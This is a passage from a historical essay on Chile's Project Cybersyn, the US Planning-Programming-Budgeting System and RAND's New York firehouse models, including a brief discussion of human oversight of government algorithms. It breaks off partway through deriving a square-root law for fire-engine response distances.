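Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970, promising to bring about socialism through elections and existing law. By the end of 1971, his government was running more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies. CORFO, the state development agency in charge of them, had never managed anything like this. The government replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors. Eden Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), a translation of the historian's first major article on the project, explains that Allende's coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, whether or not each had enough capable people. In some factories, workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

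Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO. As a student he had worked for the Chilean branch of a consultancy run by Stafford Beer, a British management expert. Beer had read Wiener's book in 1950 while working in the steel industry. On 13 July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale, and asked for advice. Beer replied that he would give up any of his current contracts for the chance to take part. He arrived in November, and CORFO paid him $500 a day.

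Beer brought the manuscript of a book, *Brain of the Firm*, which set out what he called the Viable System Model. It was meant to describe any organisation that can survive in a changing environment. He took its five levels from the human nervous system. In a state-owned company they would have been:

- System 1: the individual plants, which largely run themselves
- System 2: the channel that carries information between the plants and up to management, which Beer compared to a spinal cord
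- System 3: the director of operations, who keeps the plants working together
- System 4: a department for development and long-term planning
- System 5: the chief executive, in Chile the interventor, who sets the overall direction

The three lower levels handle routine production, much as the body keeps breathing without conscious thought. Systems 4 and 5 intervene only when System 3 cannot solve a problem in time. Most Chilean companies had nothing like System 4 and would have had to create it. Beer believed that the same five levels recurred at every scale, from a plant to a company, an industry and a nation. For CORFO as a whole, System 1 consisted of committees for industries such as textiles and steel.

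Beer explained his model to Allende on 12 November. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer came to System 5, the place he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people". Medina (2012) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that this account depends on what Beer and his interpreter remembered. If it is accurate, Allende was assuming that he and the people wanted the same things. Beer's diagram left decisions about the whole system's purpose to System 5 and had no place for people who wanted a different purpose.

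### From the factory to the operations room

Engineers visited factories, drew production flow charts and picked about five quantities to watch in each factory, such as energy use, raw materials and attendance. They also decided what range of values was normal for each quantity. Beer turned such figures into ratios. For example, a mill that makes 60 tonnes a day but could make 80 with its present resources scores 0.75, which officials can compare with a cannery's score.

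The factories sent in their figures by telex, a network of machines for exchanging typed messages. The team found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and left in storage. The project needed them because Chile was short of foreign currency and could get time on only one large computer. Factories sent data once a day, although early reports had promised control in "real time", and getting managers to do even that was a constant frustration. When the first computer took more than 48 hours to process the figures, the team moved to a less busy one.

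The software, called Cyberstride, filtered out normal figures so that managers would see only unusual ones. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, explains that it used a Bayesian forecasting method, which weighs several explanations for a new figure and revises their probabilities as more data come in. Suppose a mill's energy use jumps from 100 units to 130, and past experience makes a passing fault twice as likely as a lasting change. The next day's figure is also close to 130. If that is 20 times more likely under a lasting change, the odds become

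$$\frac{P(\text{lasting})}{P(\text{passing})} = \frac{1}{2} \times 20 = 10$$

The method could also detect the start of a trend, which gave officials a chance to act before a small decline became a large one.

When a figure looked abnormal, the design called for alerting only the manager of that enterprise. The manager then had a fixed period to solve the problem in any way he liked. If he failed, the alert went to the committee for his industry, and from there further up. Beer called these alerts "algedonic signals", from the Greek for pain and pleasure. He called setting the recovery period "designing freedom", since a longer period gave a plant more independence. The timer came from Beer's model, and no politician or manager had asked for it, so in this case the borrowed science shaped the design.

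Unresolved alerts would finally reach the operations room. Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy* describes a hexagonal room with seven fibreglass chairs, each with buttons in one armrest and an ashtray in the other. The designers chose an odd number of chairs to prevent tied votes. The wall displays looked like computer screens but were slides projected from behind the wall, where an assistant looked after the projectors and put up the alerts on strips of acrylic tape. When Allende tried the room at the end of December 1972, the summer heat had disrupted the electronics and the buttons brought up the wrong slides, but he told the team to keep going.

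Photographs of this room have made the project famous, although the room was one of its less finished parts. In *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, Figueroa (2023) complains of the "retrofuturist hype" around the project.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network linking factories and government | In regular use, the only part of which this was true |
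| Cyberstride | Software to detect unusual production figures | First results in March 1972; by May 1973, 26.7% of nationalised enterprises, with half the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some extent |
| CHECO | Simulator for testing economic policies | Still experimental |
| Operations room | Place for senior officials to discuss problems and decide | Working prototype with limited functions, never put into service |

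*Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) compares Cybersyn with the steps for data-driven government that the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2013. Chile's government had a goal (higher production), took frequent measurements, and had software, called Cyberstride, to detect problems and prompt adjustments. O'Reilly's last step is to check from time to time whether the algorithms are working. The team had little chance to do this before the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project, so nobody knows whether Cyberstride would have raised production.

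### The strike of October 1972

The telex network had its biggest test in October 1972, when some 40,000 truck owners went on strike. With financial support from the US government, they blocked roads and stopped delivering food, fuel and raw materials. Other business associations joined in. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for sectors such as transport, energy and banking, and linked them by telex. From about 2,000 messages a day, officials learned which roads were open and who was short of what. One CORFO official recalled that the network let the government co-ordinate the 200 trucks whose operators were still loyal to it.

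The strike ended on 2 November. Medina found that people inside and outside the Cybersyn team agreed that the network had helped the government survive. Allende's decision to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet also helped. The network remained useful after the strike. CORFO officials began to write a daily report on production and transport from figures a few days old, whereas the old statistics had taken about six months to arrive.

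This success is better evidence for Deutsch's ideas than for Beer's model. Officials learned quickly what was happening by reading typed messages, and they had the authority to act on it. They did not use the statistical filter, the recovery periods or the operations room. A government with the same telex machines could have done much the same without having heard of cybernetics.

According to Medina, Flores still thought Cybersyn useful but decided that it could not deal with inflation, the black market, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. He became economy minister and drifted away from the project. Beer, by contrast, wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption. He had already proposed putting meters in a sample of homes so that people watching a politician's speech on television could signal whether they liked it. Some of his Chilean colleagues told him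 that his plans were politically unrealistic.

### What the model left out

Beer wanted workers to run the system. He said nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the man who spent his life working in it, and the operations room had large buttons partly so that workers who couldn't type could use it. But he also said the buttons would eliminate "the girl" between the users and the machinery, meaning a typist. Medina concludes that the designers thought of a worker as a man in a factory. The plan for worker participation did not include the secretaries who did the typing, though they were workers too.

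Factory workers did not gain much control either. The engineers had instructions to build their models with workers' committees, but Tom Kohn, who modelled textile factories, recalled that engineers often treated workers with condescension or dealt only with management. In April 1973 he wrote to Beer that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that people accepted the work as a tool for traditional management. Most workers never learned that the system existed, though some used it. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, workers used the production figures to argue for bonuses, but the company dropped Cybersyn when its interventor, who supported the project, left.

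Workers' opinions entered the system mainly through attendance. Cyberstride measured "social unease" as the share of a plant's employees who were absent on a given day. Attendance was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the quantity that matters. Employees may stay home because they have influenza, because the buses have stopped, or because they want the government to fall. All three raise the figure, but a manager should respond to each differently. The indicator also counts employees as satisfied if they hate the government but come to work because they need the wages.

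The attendance figure illustrates a larger problem. In a feedback loop, trouble appears as a deviation from a goal, and the remedy is to bring the system back to it. The truck owners' strike did cause a deviation, since deliveries fell, but the owners rejected the government's goal itself. Officials could restore deliveries without resolving that conflict. Medina makes a similar point about labour, which did not behave like just another factor of production because workers could criticise and oppose the state. Deutsch's followers in Europe had already met the same difficulty in their theoretical work.

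Some of the government's most important opponents were outside the system. The United States had cut aid to Chile and used its influence to block bank credit, hoarders supplied the black market, and army officers were planning a coup. None of them sent in daily figures, and by 1973 they mattered more to the economy than the flow of materials through state factories. Ashby's law helps to explain why the designers could not simply add them. Opponents can invent new moves, so the government would have needed responses to disturbances no one had yet seen. Wiener's warning about short runs of data also applied, since the software used past production to estimate what was normal in an economy that was changing month by month.

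Beer later admitted that the model could not adequately represent the economic changes under Allende. Flores saw this omission almost a year before the coup but had no remedy for it. It would still be unfair to blame the model for the coup, since no management system could have stopped the air force from bombing the palace.

### Was the design decentralised?

Allende told Beer that he wanted a decentralised system, open to workers' participation and free of bureaucracy, but the press portrayed it as the opposite. In January 1973 the British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and reported that the system was secretly in operation, which Medina calls untrue. A Chilean magazine told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer.

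Beer had good reason to argue that a plant needs freedom for the whole organisation to be stable, since by Ashby's law a centre that tries to decide everything will fail. *Transitional programme*, a review of Medina's book in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, goes further and denies that the five levels are a hierarchy, though it grants that they aren't flat. It interprets System 5 as a partly independent source of long-term plans rather than a centre that gives commands, and Cybersyn as a way to bring about a workers' democracy.

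Beer's design left a tension between the freedom of individual plants and central control. He accepted that one division's needwould sometimes have to give way to those of others, and that only the top level could settle such conflicts. Medina sees the same tension in Allende, who promised wider freedoms but also said he favoured a centralised economy in which companies would follow the government's production plans. In Beer's design, a plant kept its freedom only while its figures stayed within a set range, and outside engineers normally chose both the range and the time allowed for recovery. The plant was free only to choose its methods, as a branch manager might be in a well-run company.

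Cybersyn may have been more centralised in practice than in design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that his office received the figures every afternoon and sent the results straight to CORFO, without telling the interventors. Medina writes in her later account that the team alerted the enterprise's manager first. Both may be true of different months or factories. But if what Benadof described was typical, CORFO learned of problems before the managers did, and the managers did not get their protected period in practice.

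Beer himself warned in April 1973 that if people took the invention apart and used only some of the tools, those tools could become "instruments of oppression". By then the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems. After the coup, Chilean officers questioned the team, failed to make sense of the project and dismantled the operations room.

Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, has defended it ever since. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022), he argues that critics wrongly focus on the technology, when the great contribution was the Viable System Model. He concedes that data arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time", and that the operations room was full of displays but had few means of sending decisions out. In May 1973 he wrote to Beer that ideological problems were secondary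 for the government in the short term, and that effective economic solutions would dismantle the bureaucracy. Beer thought him too technocratic. Espejo's views later shifted towards "second-order" cybernetics, which counts the people who describe a system as part of it, and towards the relationships between people in organisations.

Espejo cites his later work as a consultant as evidence. He sold an improved version of the Chilean software to large European companies and found that they valued his help in understanding their structure more than the program. In Uruguay, the president's office adopted the software in the 1980s without the organisational model. Espejo admires the result but says such a system may make a society more efficient without making it more effective. The clients' satisfaction suggests that the model helps managers think, but it is weaker evidence that the model suits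 a country, because a democratic government, unlike a company, cannot dismiss people who reject its goals.

### "Human in the loop"

Control engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person carries out one of the steps, such as a pilot who watches an instrument and moves a stick. They measure that person much as they would any other component. In the 1940s the British engineer Arnold Tustin recorded how gunners tracked a target with a powered turret, and wrote equations for their responses, including the delay. A designer can use such equations to work out whether the loop will settle or swing back and forth like the stock of steel. People who write AI policy have borrowed the phrase, usually without the measurements, to mean that someone must review an AI system's output or be able to override it. That helps only if the reviewer has time to think, enough information to recognise a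 mistake and the authority to say no.

Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. They often defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green thinks the rules may do harm, because an agency can point to its human reviewer to justify using a faulty algorithm. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is more detailed than most such policies. For high-risk systems, it requires overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it. They must also have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review. Reviewers with the authority to object may still let mistakes through if objecting means more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman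 and colleagues reported a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions.

Beer's design at least stated how long a manager had to respond, and let him choose the remedy. By Ashby's law, a reviewer who can only approve or reject has too few responses for a system that can go wrong in many ways. But a reviewer with more time and more options would still be working towards a goal someone else had set. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and then submit their case to public review. The public could then object to the government automating that decision at all, which a reviewer judging one case at a time cannot do.

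## Systems analysis in the US federal budget, 1961–1971

Systems analysis compares different ways to reach a stated objective by modelling what each would cost and achieve. Like a feedback loop, it can't run until somebody sets its goal. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed the method after the Second World War to choose between weapons. In the 1960s the Defense Department built its budget around it, and President Lyndon Johnson then ordered civilian departments to do the same. The civilian experiment lasted six years, but the Defense Department kept the system for decades.

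### From bombers to budgets

In the 1940s, planners compared bombers mainly by altitude, speed and payload. According to Novick's *Origin and History of Program Budgeting* (1966), RAND's staff soon decided that these standards were too narrow. In their first "weapons systems analysis", completed in 1949, they also considered a weapon's demands on the American economy and its effect on the enemy's. They used dollars as the common measure.

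RAND's best-known study of this kind began with a question about where the Air Force should put its overseas bases. In 1954 Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues compared whole systems of aircraft, bases, tankers and fuel. They found that a surprise attack could destroy bombers stationed near the Soviet Union before they took off, a risk that a planner comparing only building sites would have missed. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases for refuelling.

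The analysts had trouble working out costs because Air Force accounts listed pay, construction and equipment separately. Nobody could look up the full cost of a fleet of B-52s with its crews and airfields. In 1953 David Novick, who worked on costs at RAND, proposed a "program budget", which would group spending by purpose. He recalled that the Air Force was less than fully enthusiastic about it.

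Novick also traced the idea to sources outside RAND. General Motors had used a similar system in the 1920s, after DuPont invested in the company. During the Second World War, federal officials had rationed copper, steel and aluminium among military and civilian uses, because at some point bearings for the 2,000th bomber mattered less than bearings for a hospital refrigerator. Novick was speaking to civil servants who had to adopt the system, so he had a reason to play down its military origins. But his examples show that business and wartime planners already knew the basic idea of comparing what the next unit of a scarce resource would achieve in each use.

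In 1959, Alain Enthoven, a young RAND economist, was frustrated that good studies were being filed away. He recalled in *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968) that his superior, Charles Hitch, suggested he spend a year at the Pentagon. President Kennedy then chose Robert McNamara, the president of Ford, as secretary of defense, and McNamara made Hitch his comptroller. Hitch, who had just published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) with his RAND colleague Roland McKean, telephoned Enthoven almost at once.

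They took over a budget that was hard to use for making choices. The armed services knew little about one another's forces, and their budgets were only loosely connected to defence plans. Some of the worst confusion had already gone. *Financing the Fight* (Hale, 2021) reports that an earlier comptroller had found the Bethesda Naval Hospital running on 269 separate funding sources, including one for water coolers.

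### How the system worked

Hitch and Enthoven's Planning, Programming, Budgeting System (PPBS) combined RAND's systems analysis with Novick's program budgeting. Staff began by stating an objective and finding a way to measure progress towards it. McNamara judged nuclear forces mainly by how much damage they could still do to the Soviet Union after a Soviet surprise attack.

The next step was to group all spending that served the objective, regardless of service. This put the Navy's missile submarines in the same category as the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. In 1961 the Navy had shown McNamara a careful calculation of how many submarines the country needed, working back from a list of targets, but never mentioned the Air Force, which at the time commanded most of the strategic nuclear weapons.

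Staff then listed alternatives. Before 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, recommended forces to the secretary of defense without pricing them, and the accountants recommended budgets without specifying what forces they would buy. Enthoven's office priced the forces, worked out what the budgets would buy, and added options between the two.

Analysts modelled the cost and effect of each option. If they were unsure of a number, they ran the calculation with low, high and most likely values. The uncertainty didn't matter much if all three gave the same answer. When the answers differed, the secretary might want to pay for some insurance, which was one reason for having bombers, submarines and underground missiles at the same time.

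The secretary could then choose the option with the largest effect for a fixed sum, or the cheapest option that achieved a fixed effect. Staff added the decision to a five-year plan, since a weapon that is cheap in its first year may be expensive once it needs crews and repairs. Enthoven expected the plan to change as the department found better options.

The method worked well on a proposed defence against Soviet missiles. The Army and Enthoven's office disagreed about dozens of points, including whether to protect every city or wait until an attack was under way and then give up some cities to save others. When Enthoven and the secretary of the Army went through the calculations, they found that this choice made little difference and that the results depended far more on whether the Soviet Union would respond by adding warheads and decoys. The Army had assumed, without saying so, that it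 wouldn't, because the Army used official intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces, and the forecasters had assumed that the United States would build no missile defence.

McNamara himself recognized the importance of the Soviet response, using calculations by Enthoven's staff. Their table showed results with and without a response, and McNamara had to judge which was likely. Enthoven called this "analysis as the servant of judgment". He didn't think such problems had a best answer, and mainly wanted to avoid disasters and gross waste.

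### The price of averting a death

On 25 August 1965, Johnson ordered departments across the government to adopt the system. According to *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966), they had to define their main objectives, compare ways of reaching them and plan several years ahead, and most first used the system for the spending plans they submitted in May 1966. Held remarked that the system sounded "merely sensible" but might also be revolutionary.

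The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare produced the most famous civilian example in 1966. Its analysts compared programmes against several diseases and against road injuries, and estimated what it would cost to avert one death with each. Robert Grosse, one of the officials responsible, described the work in *Problems of Resource Allocation in Health*, a chapter in a compendium on PPBS that Congress's Joint Economic Committee published in 1969. The estimates for cancer screening covered the years 1968 to 1972:

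| Cancer | Programme cost | Examinations | Cases found | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervix | $97.75 million | 9,363,000 | 107,045 | 44,084 | $2,217 |
| Breast | $17.75 million | 2,280,000 | 13,628 | 2,936 | $6,046 |
| Head and neck | $13.25 million | 609,000 | 982 | 303 | $43,729 |
| Colon and rectum | $13.3 million | 662,000 | 1,334 | 288 | $46,181 |

The last column is the programme's cost divided by the deaths it averts, but it helps to split it into parts:

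$$\text{cost per death averted} = \frac{\text{cost per examination} \times \text{examinations per case found}}{\text{deaths averted per case found}}$$

For cervical cancer, an examination cost $10.44, doctors had to examine about 87 women to find one case, and finding a case averted 0.41 deaths on average. For colorectal cancer, an examination cost $20.10, doctors had to examine 496 people to find one case, and finding a case averted 0.22 deaths. Together, these differences made averting a death from colorectal cancer about 21 times as expensive as averting one from cervical cancer.

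At these rates, a million dollars spent on cervical cancer would avert about 451 deaths, while the same amount spent on cancer of the colon and rectum would avert about 22. An official who had seen only the two budgets could not have known this. More money for the same colorectal examination would achieve little, so it might be better to pay for research into a cheaper or more accurate one.

These figures are averages, but an official reallocating money needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve. Screening programmes usually reach willing patients first. As a programme expands, it may have to spend more to find each additional woman, or examine women who are less likely to be ill. The gap between the two cancers is so wide that their ranking would probably stay the same, but few people would expect the second hundred million dollars for cervical screening to achieve as much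 as the first.

The programme with the lowest cost per death averted was a campaign to persuade people to wear seat belts. The analysts estimated that about $2 million would avert nearly 23,000 deaths, at $87 each. This assumed that the campaign would change people's behaviour, which nobody had shown. Leon Robertson and colleagues later tested this assumption in a city with two separate television cables. For nine months they showed seat-belt messages to households on one cable only, and in 1974 they reported that those households wore belts no more often than the others. Their result doesn't rule out every possible campaign, but it casts doubt on the assumption behind the $87 estimate.

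Arthritis had no figure in the cost-per-death column, because it disables many people and kills few. The analysts also calculated the earnings and medical costs a programme would save for each dollar spent. By that measure the arthritis programme did very well, saving about $42 per dollar. But valuing health by earnings gives less weight to people who earn little, and it counts pain only if the pain keeps someone from working or sends them to a doctor. Neither measure showed whether a programme would reach poor patients or mainly those who already saw a doctor regularly.

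A department could add columns for some of these things, but it would still have to decide how much each was worth. William Gorham, the assistant secretary in charge of the department's analysis, told Congress in 1967 that no amount of analysis would show whether the country gained more from sending a poor child to preschool or from treating an old man.

### Whose objectives?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that budgeting was about choices like Gorham's. *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) described a budget as the record of a struggle over whose preferences would prevail. *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966) argued that advocates of program budgeting were presenting a proposed change in politics as a gain in efficiency. An analyst would need a theory of what government ought to do to say which objectives it should pursue, and how much of each. Systems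 analysis contains no such theory, so its users have to get their objectives elsewhere.

Politicians can often agree on a sum of money without agreeing on its purpose. In 1964 members of Congress from cities voted for farm subsidies, and members from farming districts helped them pass the Food Stamp Act. Some supporters of food stamps wanted to feed poor families, and others wanted to sell more food. An analyst who had to state one objective would measure either nutrition or farm income, and the two measures might favour different programmes. Wildavsky feared that insisting on clear objectives would turn a manageable argument about amounts into a much harder one about purposes.

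Enthoven described with some pride a case that illustrates the problem. Coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on imports of heavy fuel oil, which power stations in the Northeast burned, and argued that this would create jobs in Appalachia. McNamara, who was leading a cabinet committee on the question, asked Hitch and Enthoven for an analysis. They found that each new job would cost electricity users at least $12,000 a year, and probably many times that, so there had to be better ways to create employment. This was useful to anyone who cared about employment, but the companies also wanted to sell coal and carry freight, and a cheaper job scheme wouldn't have helped them do either. By accepting job creation as the objective, the economists showed that the companies' argument was weak but left open how much the companies' interests should count. The government did nothing, partly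 because the economists also predicted that nuclear power would soon make the question irrelevant.

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Henry Jackson had similar doubts about using the system in diplomacy. *Planning-Programming-Budgeting*, the record of its hearings in the 90th Congress (1967–68), observes that PPBS "assumes a means-ends calculus" and relies heavily on numbers, while in foreign policy intangibles often outweigh anything measurable.

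Enthoven replied that bargaining before 1961 had harmed the public interest by letting the services and their supporters divide up the defence budget in ways they could all tolerate. He wanted officials to state what they were trying to do and how they measured it, so that Congress and the public could disagree with them. He also insisted that every interested party should be able to see each study and check it for hidden assumptions. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, made a more modest case in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that bargaining would continue and thought analysts should take part in it as advocates for efficiency.

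Schultze's version withstands most of Wildavsky's criticism. People who disagree about goals can still want to know that one screening programme averts a death for $2,217 and another for $46,181. But Schultze was defending analysis as a source of arguments, while Johnson had ordered a more ambitious system, in which every agency would organise its whole budget by objectives.

### Six years in the civilian agencies

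In their chapter of the 1969 compendium, Keith Marvin and Andrew Rouse surveyed how federal agencies were using PPBS and found very uneven progress, which depended heavily on whether the head of an agency wanted analysis and used it. The same year, Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Rouse reported that most of the 16 agencies they studied planned and budgeted much as they had before PPBS.

Agencies had to submit programme memoranda, special studies and a multi-year financial plan to the Budget Bureau. But Congress still voted money under the old headings, so staff also had to prepare a conventional budget and translate between the two. A bureau chief who wanted an appropriation had good reason to put the conventional budget first. Many agencies also had few trained analysts and little idea of what their programmes achieved.

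By 1969 Wildavsky thought that the paperwork was harming the analysis. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, he complained that agencies were producing huge quantities of material that was no use to decision-makers. He wrote that "the shotgun marriage between policy analysis and budgeting should be annulled," and he wanted agencies to choose a few important questions and study those properly, outside the annual budget.

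The system ended on 21 June 1971, when the Office of Management and Budget, the Budget Bureau's successor, told agencies in a memorandum that they no longer had to submit the plans, programme memoranda and studies. Allen Schick argued in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the system had failed because it never became part of the routines officials used to prepare and justify budgets. The analysts worked in separate offices, and the budget staff could ignore them.

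Schick's explanation and Wildavsky's are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If routine was the main trouble, as Schick argued, a more patient government with better-trained staff might have succeeded. Better staff would only have made the trouble clearer if it was disagreement about ends, as Wildavsky argued. The evidence from the agencies fits Schick better, because most of them gave up long before they had to settle deep conflicts over objectives. But Wildavsky's argument helps explain why Congress, whose members disagreed about ends, had little interest in changing its own procedures.

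Many of the analysts' careers outlasted the system. Alice Rivlin, who followed Gorham at the health department, became the first director of the Congressional Budget Office in 1975. RAND began advising New York City in 1968 and opened a graduate school in 1970 to teach its approach. *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (Enthoven, 2019) counts the school among the movement's lasting results.

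### Why the Pentagon kept it

McNamara had advantages that few secretaries of civilian departments shared. He had the authority to set objectives for all the services, and a staff whose first loyalty was to him. He also used the analysis himself, which Marvin and Rouse found to be very important elsewhere.

This concentration of authority worried some of the system's founders. McKean had written the standard textbook with Hitch, but in 1963 and 1964 he worked with James Schlesinger, another RAND economist, on a paper about the drawbacks of central control. In extracts reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting*, they argue that organisations tend to add layers of control because the benefits are easy to see. A new check prevents a mistake that everyone remembers, but the lost time, weaker incentives and unexplored options it causes are less obvious.

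They proposed that a secretary should keep control of large decisions that affect one another, such as the overall mix of forces, because one service can undermine the others by pursuing its own aims. The services should run small, independent research projects, which carry less of that risk. They also warned against rewarding performance on a single measure. If a contractor earns a bonus for delivering a weapon by a certain date, workers may rush to meet it and neglect the weapon's reliability. Users of PPBS could also easily overlook the costs of the system itself, although it was supposed to reveal full costs.

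Melvin Laird, who became defense secretary in 1969, gave the services more freedom. He set their spending limits, told them roughly what to plan for, let them draw up their own budgets, and had his staff review the results. Hale thinks this is probably why the system survived, since many later secretaries would not have wanted to make most budget decisions themselves. Schlesinger inherited the arrangement when he became secretary in 1973.

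Hale, who was the department's comptroller from 2009 to 2014, judges that the system produces clearly better budgets than those of the 1950s. It helps officials find duplication and see what a decision will cost in later years. But he reports that its slowness makes it hard for the department to adopt fast-changing technologies, and that attempts to streamline it have mostly failed. McKean and Schlesinger expected people to neglect this kind of drawback. In 2024 a commission Congress had set up to study the process recommended replacing it.

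### Did systems analysts run the Vietnam War?

McNamara's Systems Analysis office had a limited part in America's conduct of the war in Vietnam, although people often blame systems analysis for it. McNamara was responsible for both the office and the war, and he liked to follow the war through statistics. Enthoven said in 1968 that he lived "several years in the future", planning forces, and had never been close to the handling of crises. His staff did work on supplies and troop numbers. In 1966, for example, he flew to Hawaii about once a month with another official to review bomb production, because commanders feared a shortage.

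Enthoven had an interest in distancing himself from an unpopular war, but documents from the time support him. In the spring of 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for up to 200,000 more troops. He hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Enthoven's office studied accounts of 56 engagements and concluded that the enemy had chosen the time and place of more than three-quarters of them. The enemy could therefore limit its losses, and more American troops would not wear it down. Enthoven advised McNamara against the increase, and Johnson approved a much smaller increase.

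The notorious "body count" of enemy dead came from the military command in Vietnam, which used it as a proxy for progress. Commanders wanted high figures, and it was often hard to tell dead guerrillas from dead villagers. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed fellow army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% said that the count was often inflated. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his former deputy K. Wayne Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis, and that the Joint Chiefs had tried to restrict the circulation of their office's reports on it. More analysis might well have shown sooner that the strategy was failing, but Johnson would still have had to judge how much an independent South Vietnam was worth to the United States.

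## Computer models and firehouse closings in New York City

In January 1968 RAND's analysts began to study New York City's fire engines with methods they had developed for choosing bombers. Mayor John Lindsay had promised to reform the city's government. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, wanted a research institute devoted to the city's problems, and when he couldn't get the Ford Foundation to pay for one he went to RAND. The New York City-RAND Institute also worked on policing, housing and hospitals. Many considered the fire project its greatest success, but critics blame the project for much of the destruction of the South Bronx. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, tell the project's history partly from memory, since Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers.

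The Fire Department received 116,000 alarms in 1963 and 227,000 in 1968, while its firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck, were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour.

### Why a second engine did not halve the work

The researchers slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and spent months cleaning up punch cards that recorded five years of alarms. They also built a computer simulation of the Bronx. Swersey (1971) explained in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection* that the program generated incidents at random, sent companies from their real locations and recorded how long each vehicle took to arrive. The department could use it to compare policies that would have been too dangerous to try on real fires.

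In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same Bronx firehouse as the overworked Engine 82. Officials expected Engine 82's work to fall by half, but in 1968 it was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. The simulation helped to explain this result. Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, a long defence of her father, John O'Hagan, who was chief of the department at the time, quotes RAND's explanation. Dispatchers had to send three engines and two ladder trucks to an alarm if they were free, and at least one of each if they weren't. At busy times, the new company often went along as an unneeded second or third engine to rubbish fires and false alarms.

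The unions wanted more companies, while managers wanted to send fewer to each alarm from a street box. Swersey and his colleagues found that a combination worked best. Dispatchers would send a smaller first response, and the department would add a few companies during the busy night hours. In the simulation, this reduced each crew's workload and got every vehicle to fires sooner, even the third engine, because more companies were free. The department adopted the plan.

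### Travel time as a proxy

The department's main purpose was to limit deaths and damage, but both were hard to use in deciding where a firehouse should be. Fires killed 310 people in 1970, the worst year, which was fewer than one death for each of the city's about 375 companies. Nobody could tell from a year's deaths whether one firehouse was in the right place.

Swersey divided what happens after a fire starts into stages. Someone notices the fire and raises the alarm, a dispatcher sends companies, and the crews drive there and put it out. In *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, Walker (1975) pointed out that moving a company generally changes only the drive. Driving time is easy to measure. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed using "internal" measures of this kind as proxies for "global" ones, such as lives and property lost.

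The modellers measured response time only up to the moment a company reached the alarm box. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, object that it can take another two to ten minutes to get water on a fire, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book *A Plague on Your Houses*, also describes a memo that Edward Ignall sent to colleagues in 1972 or 1973. Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed to find out by comparing property damage with the distance companies had travelled. He warned that the records contained no response times, and that some fires grow faster than others or burn for longer before anyone notices.

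RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), published after the institute had closed, examined 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. In buildings that weren't fireproof, the share of fires already serious when a company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. At that rate, lengthening the drive by a tenth of a mile would raise the share by about half a percent. This suggests that a single closing would do little harm by delaying the first company. But the study didn't measure what happened after the first company arrived, so it provides little evidence about the harm from waiting for a second engine when the nearby companies are all busy.

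### The square-root rule

Kolesar had spent many days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, and he wondered whether there was a simple law for how many fire companies a city needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately answered that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because "distance is the square root of area". They spent months developing and testing the idea, and published it in 1973 as *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*.

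Suppose that $N$ companies share an area $A$ evenly, so that each covers $A/N$. If each company's patch is a square, its sides are $\sqrt{A/N}$ long. The average drive within a patch is proportional to the length of its sides, which gives

$$D = c\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}$$

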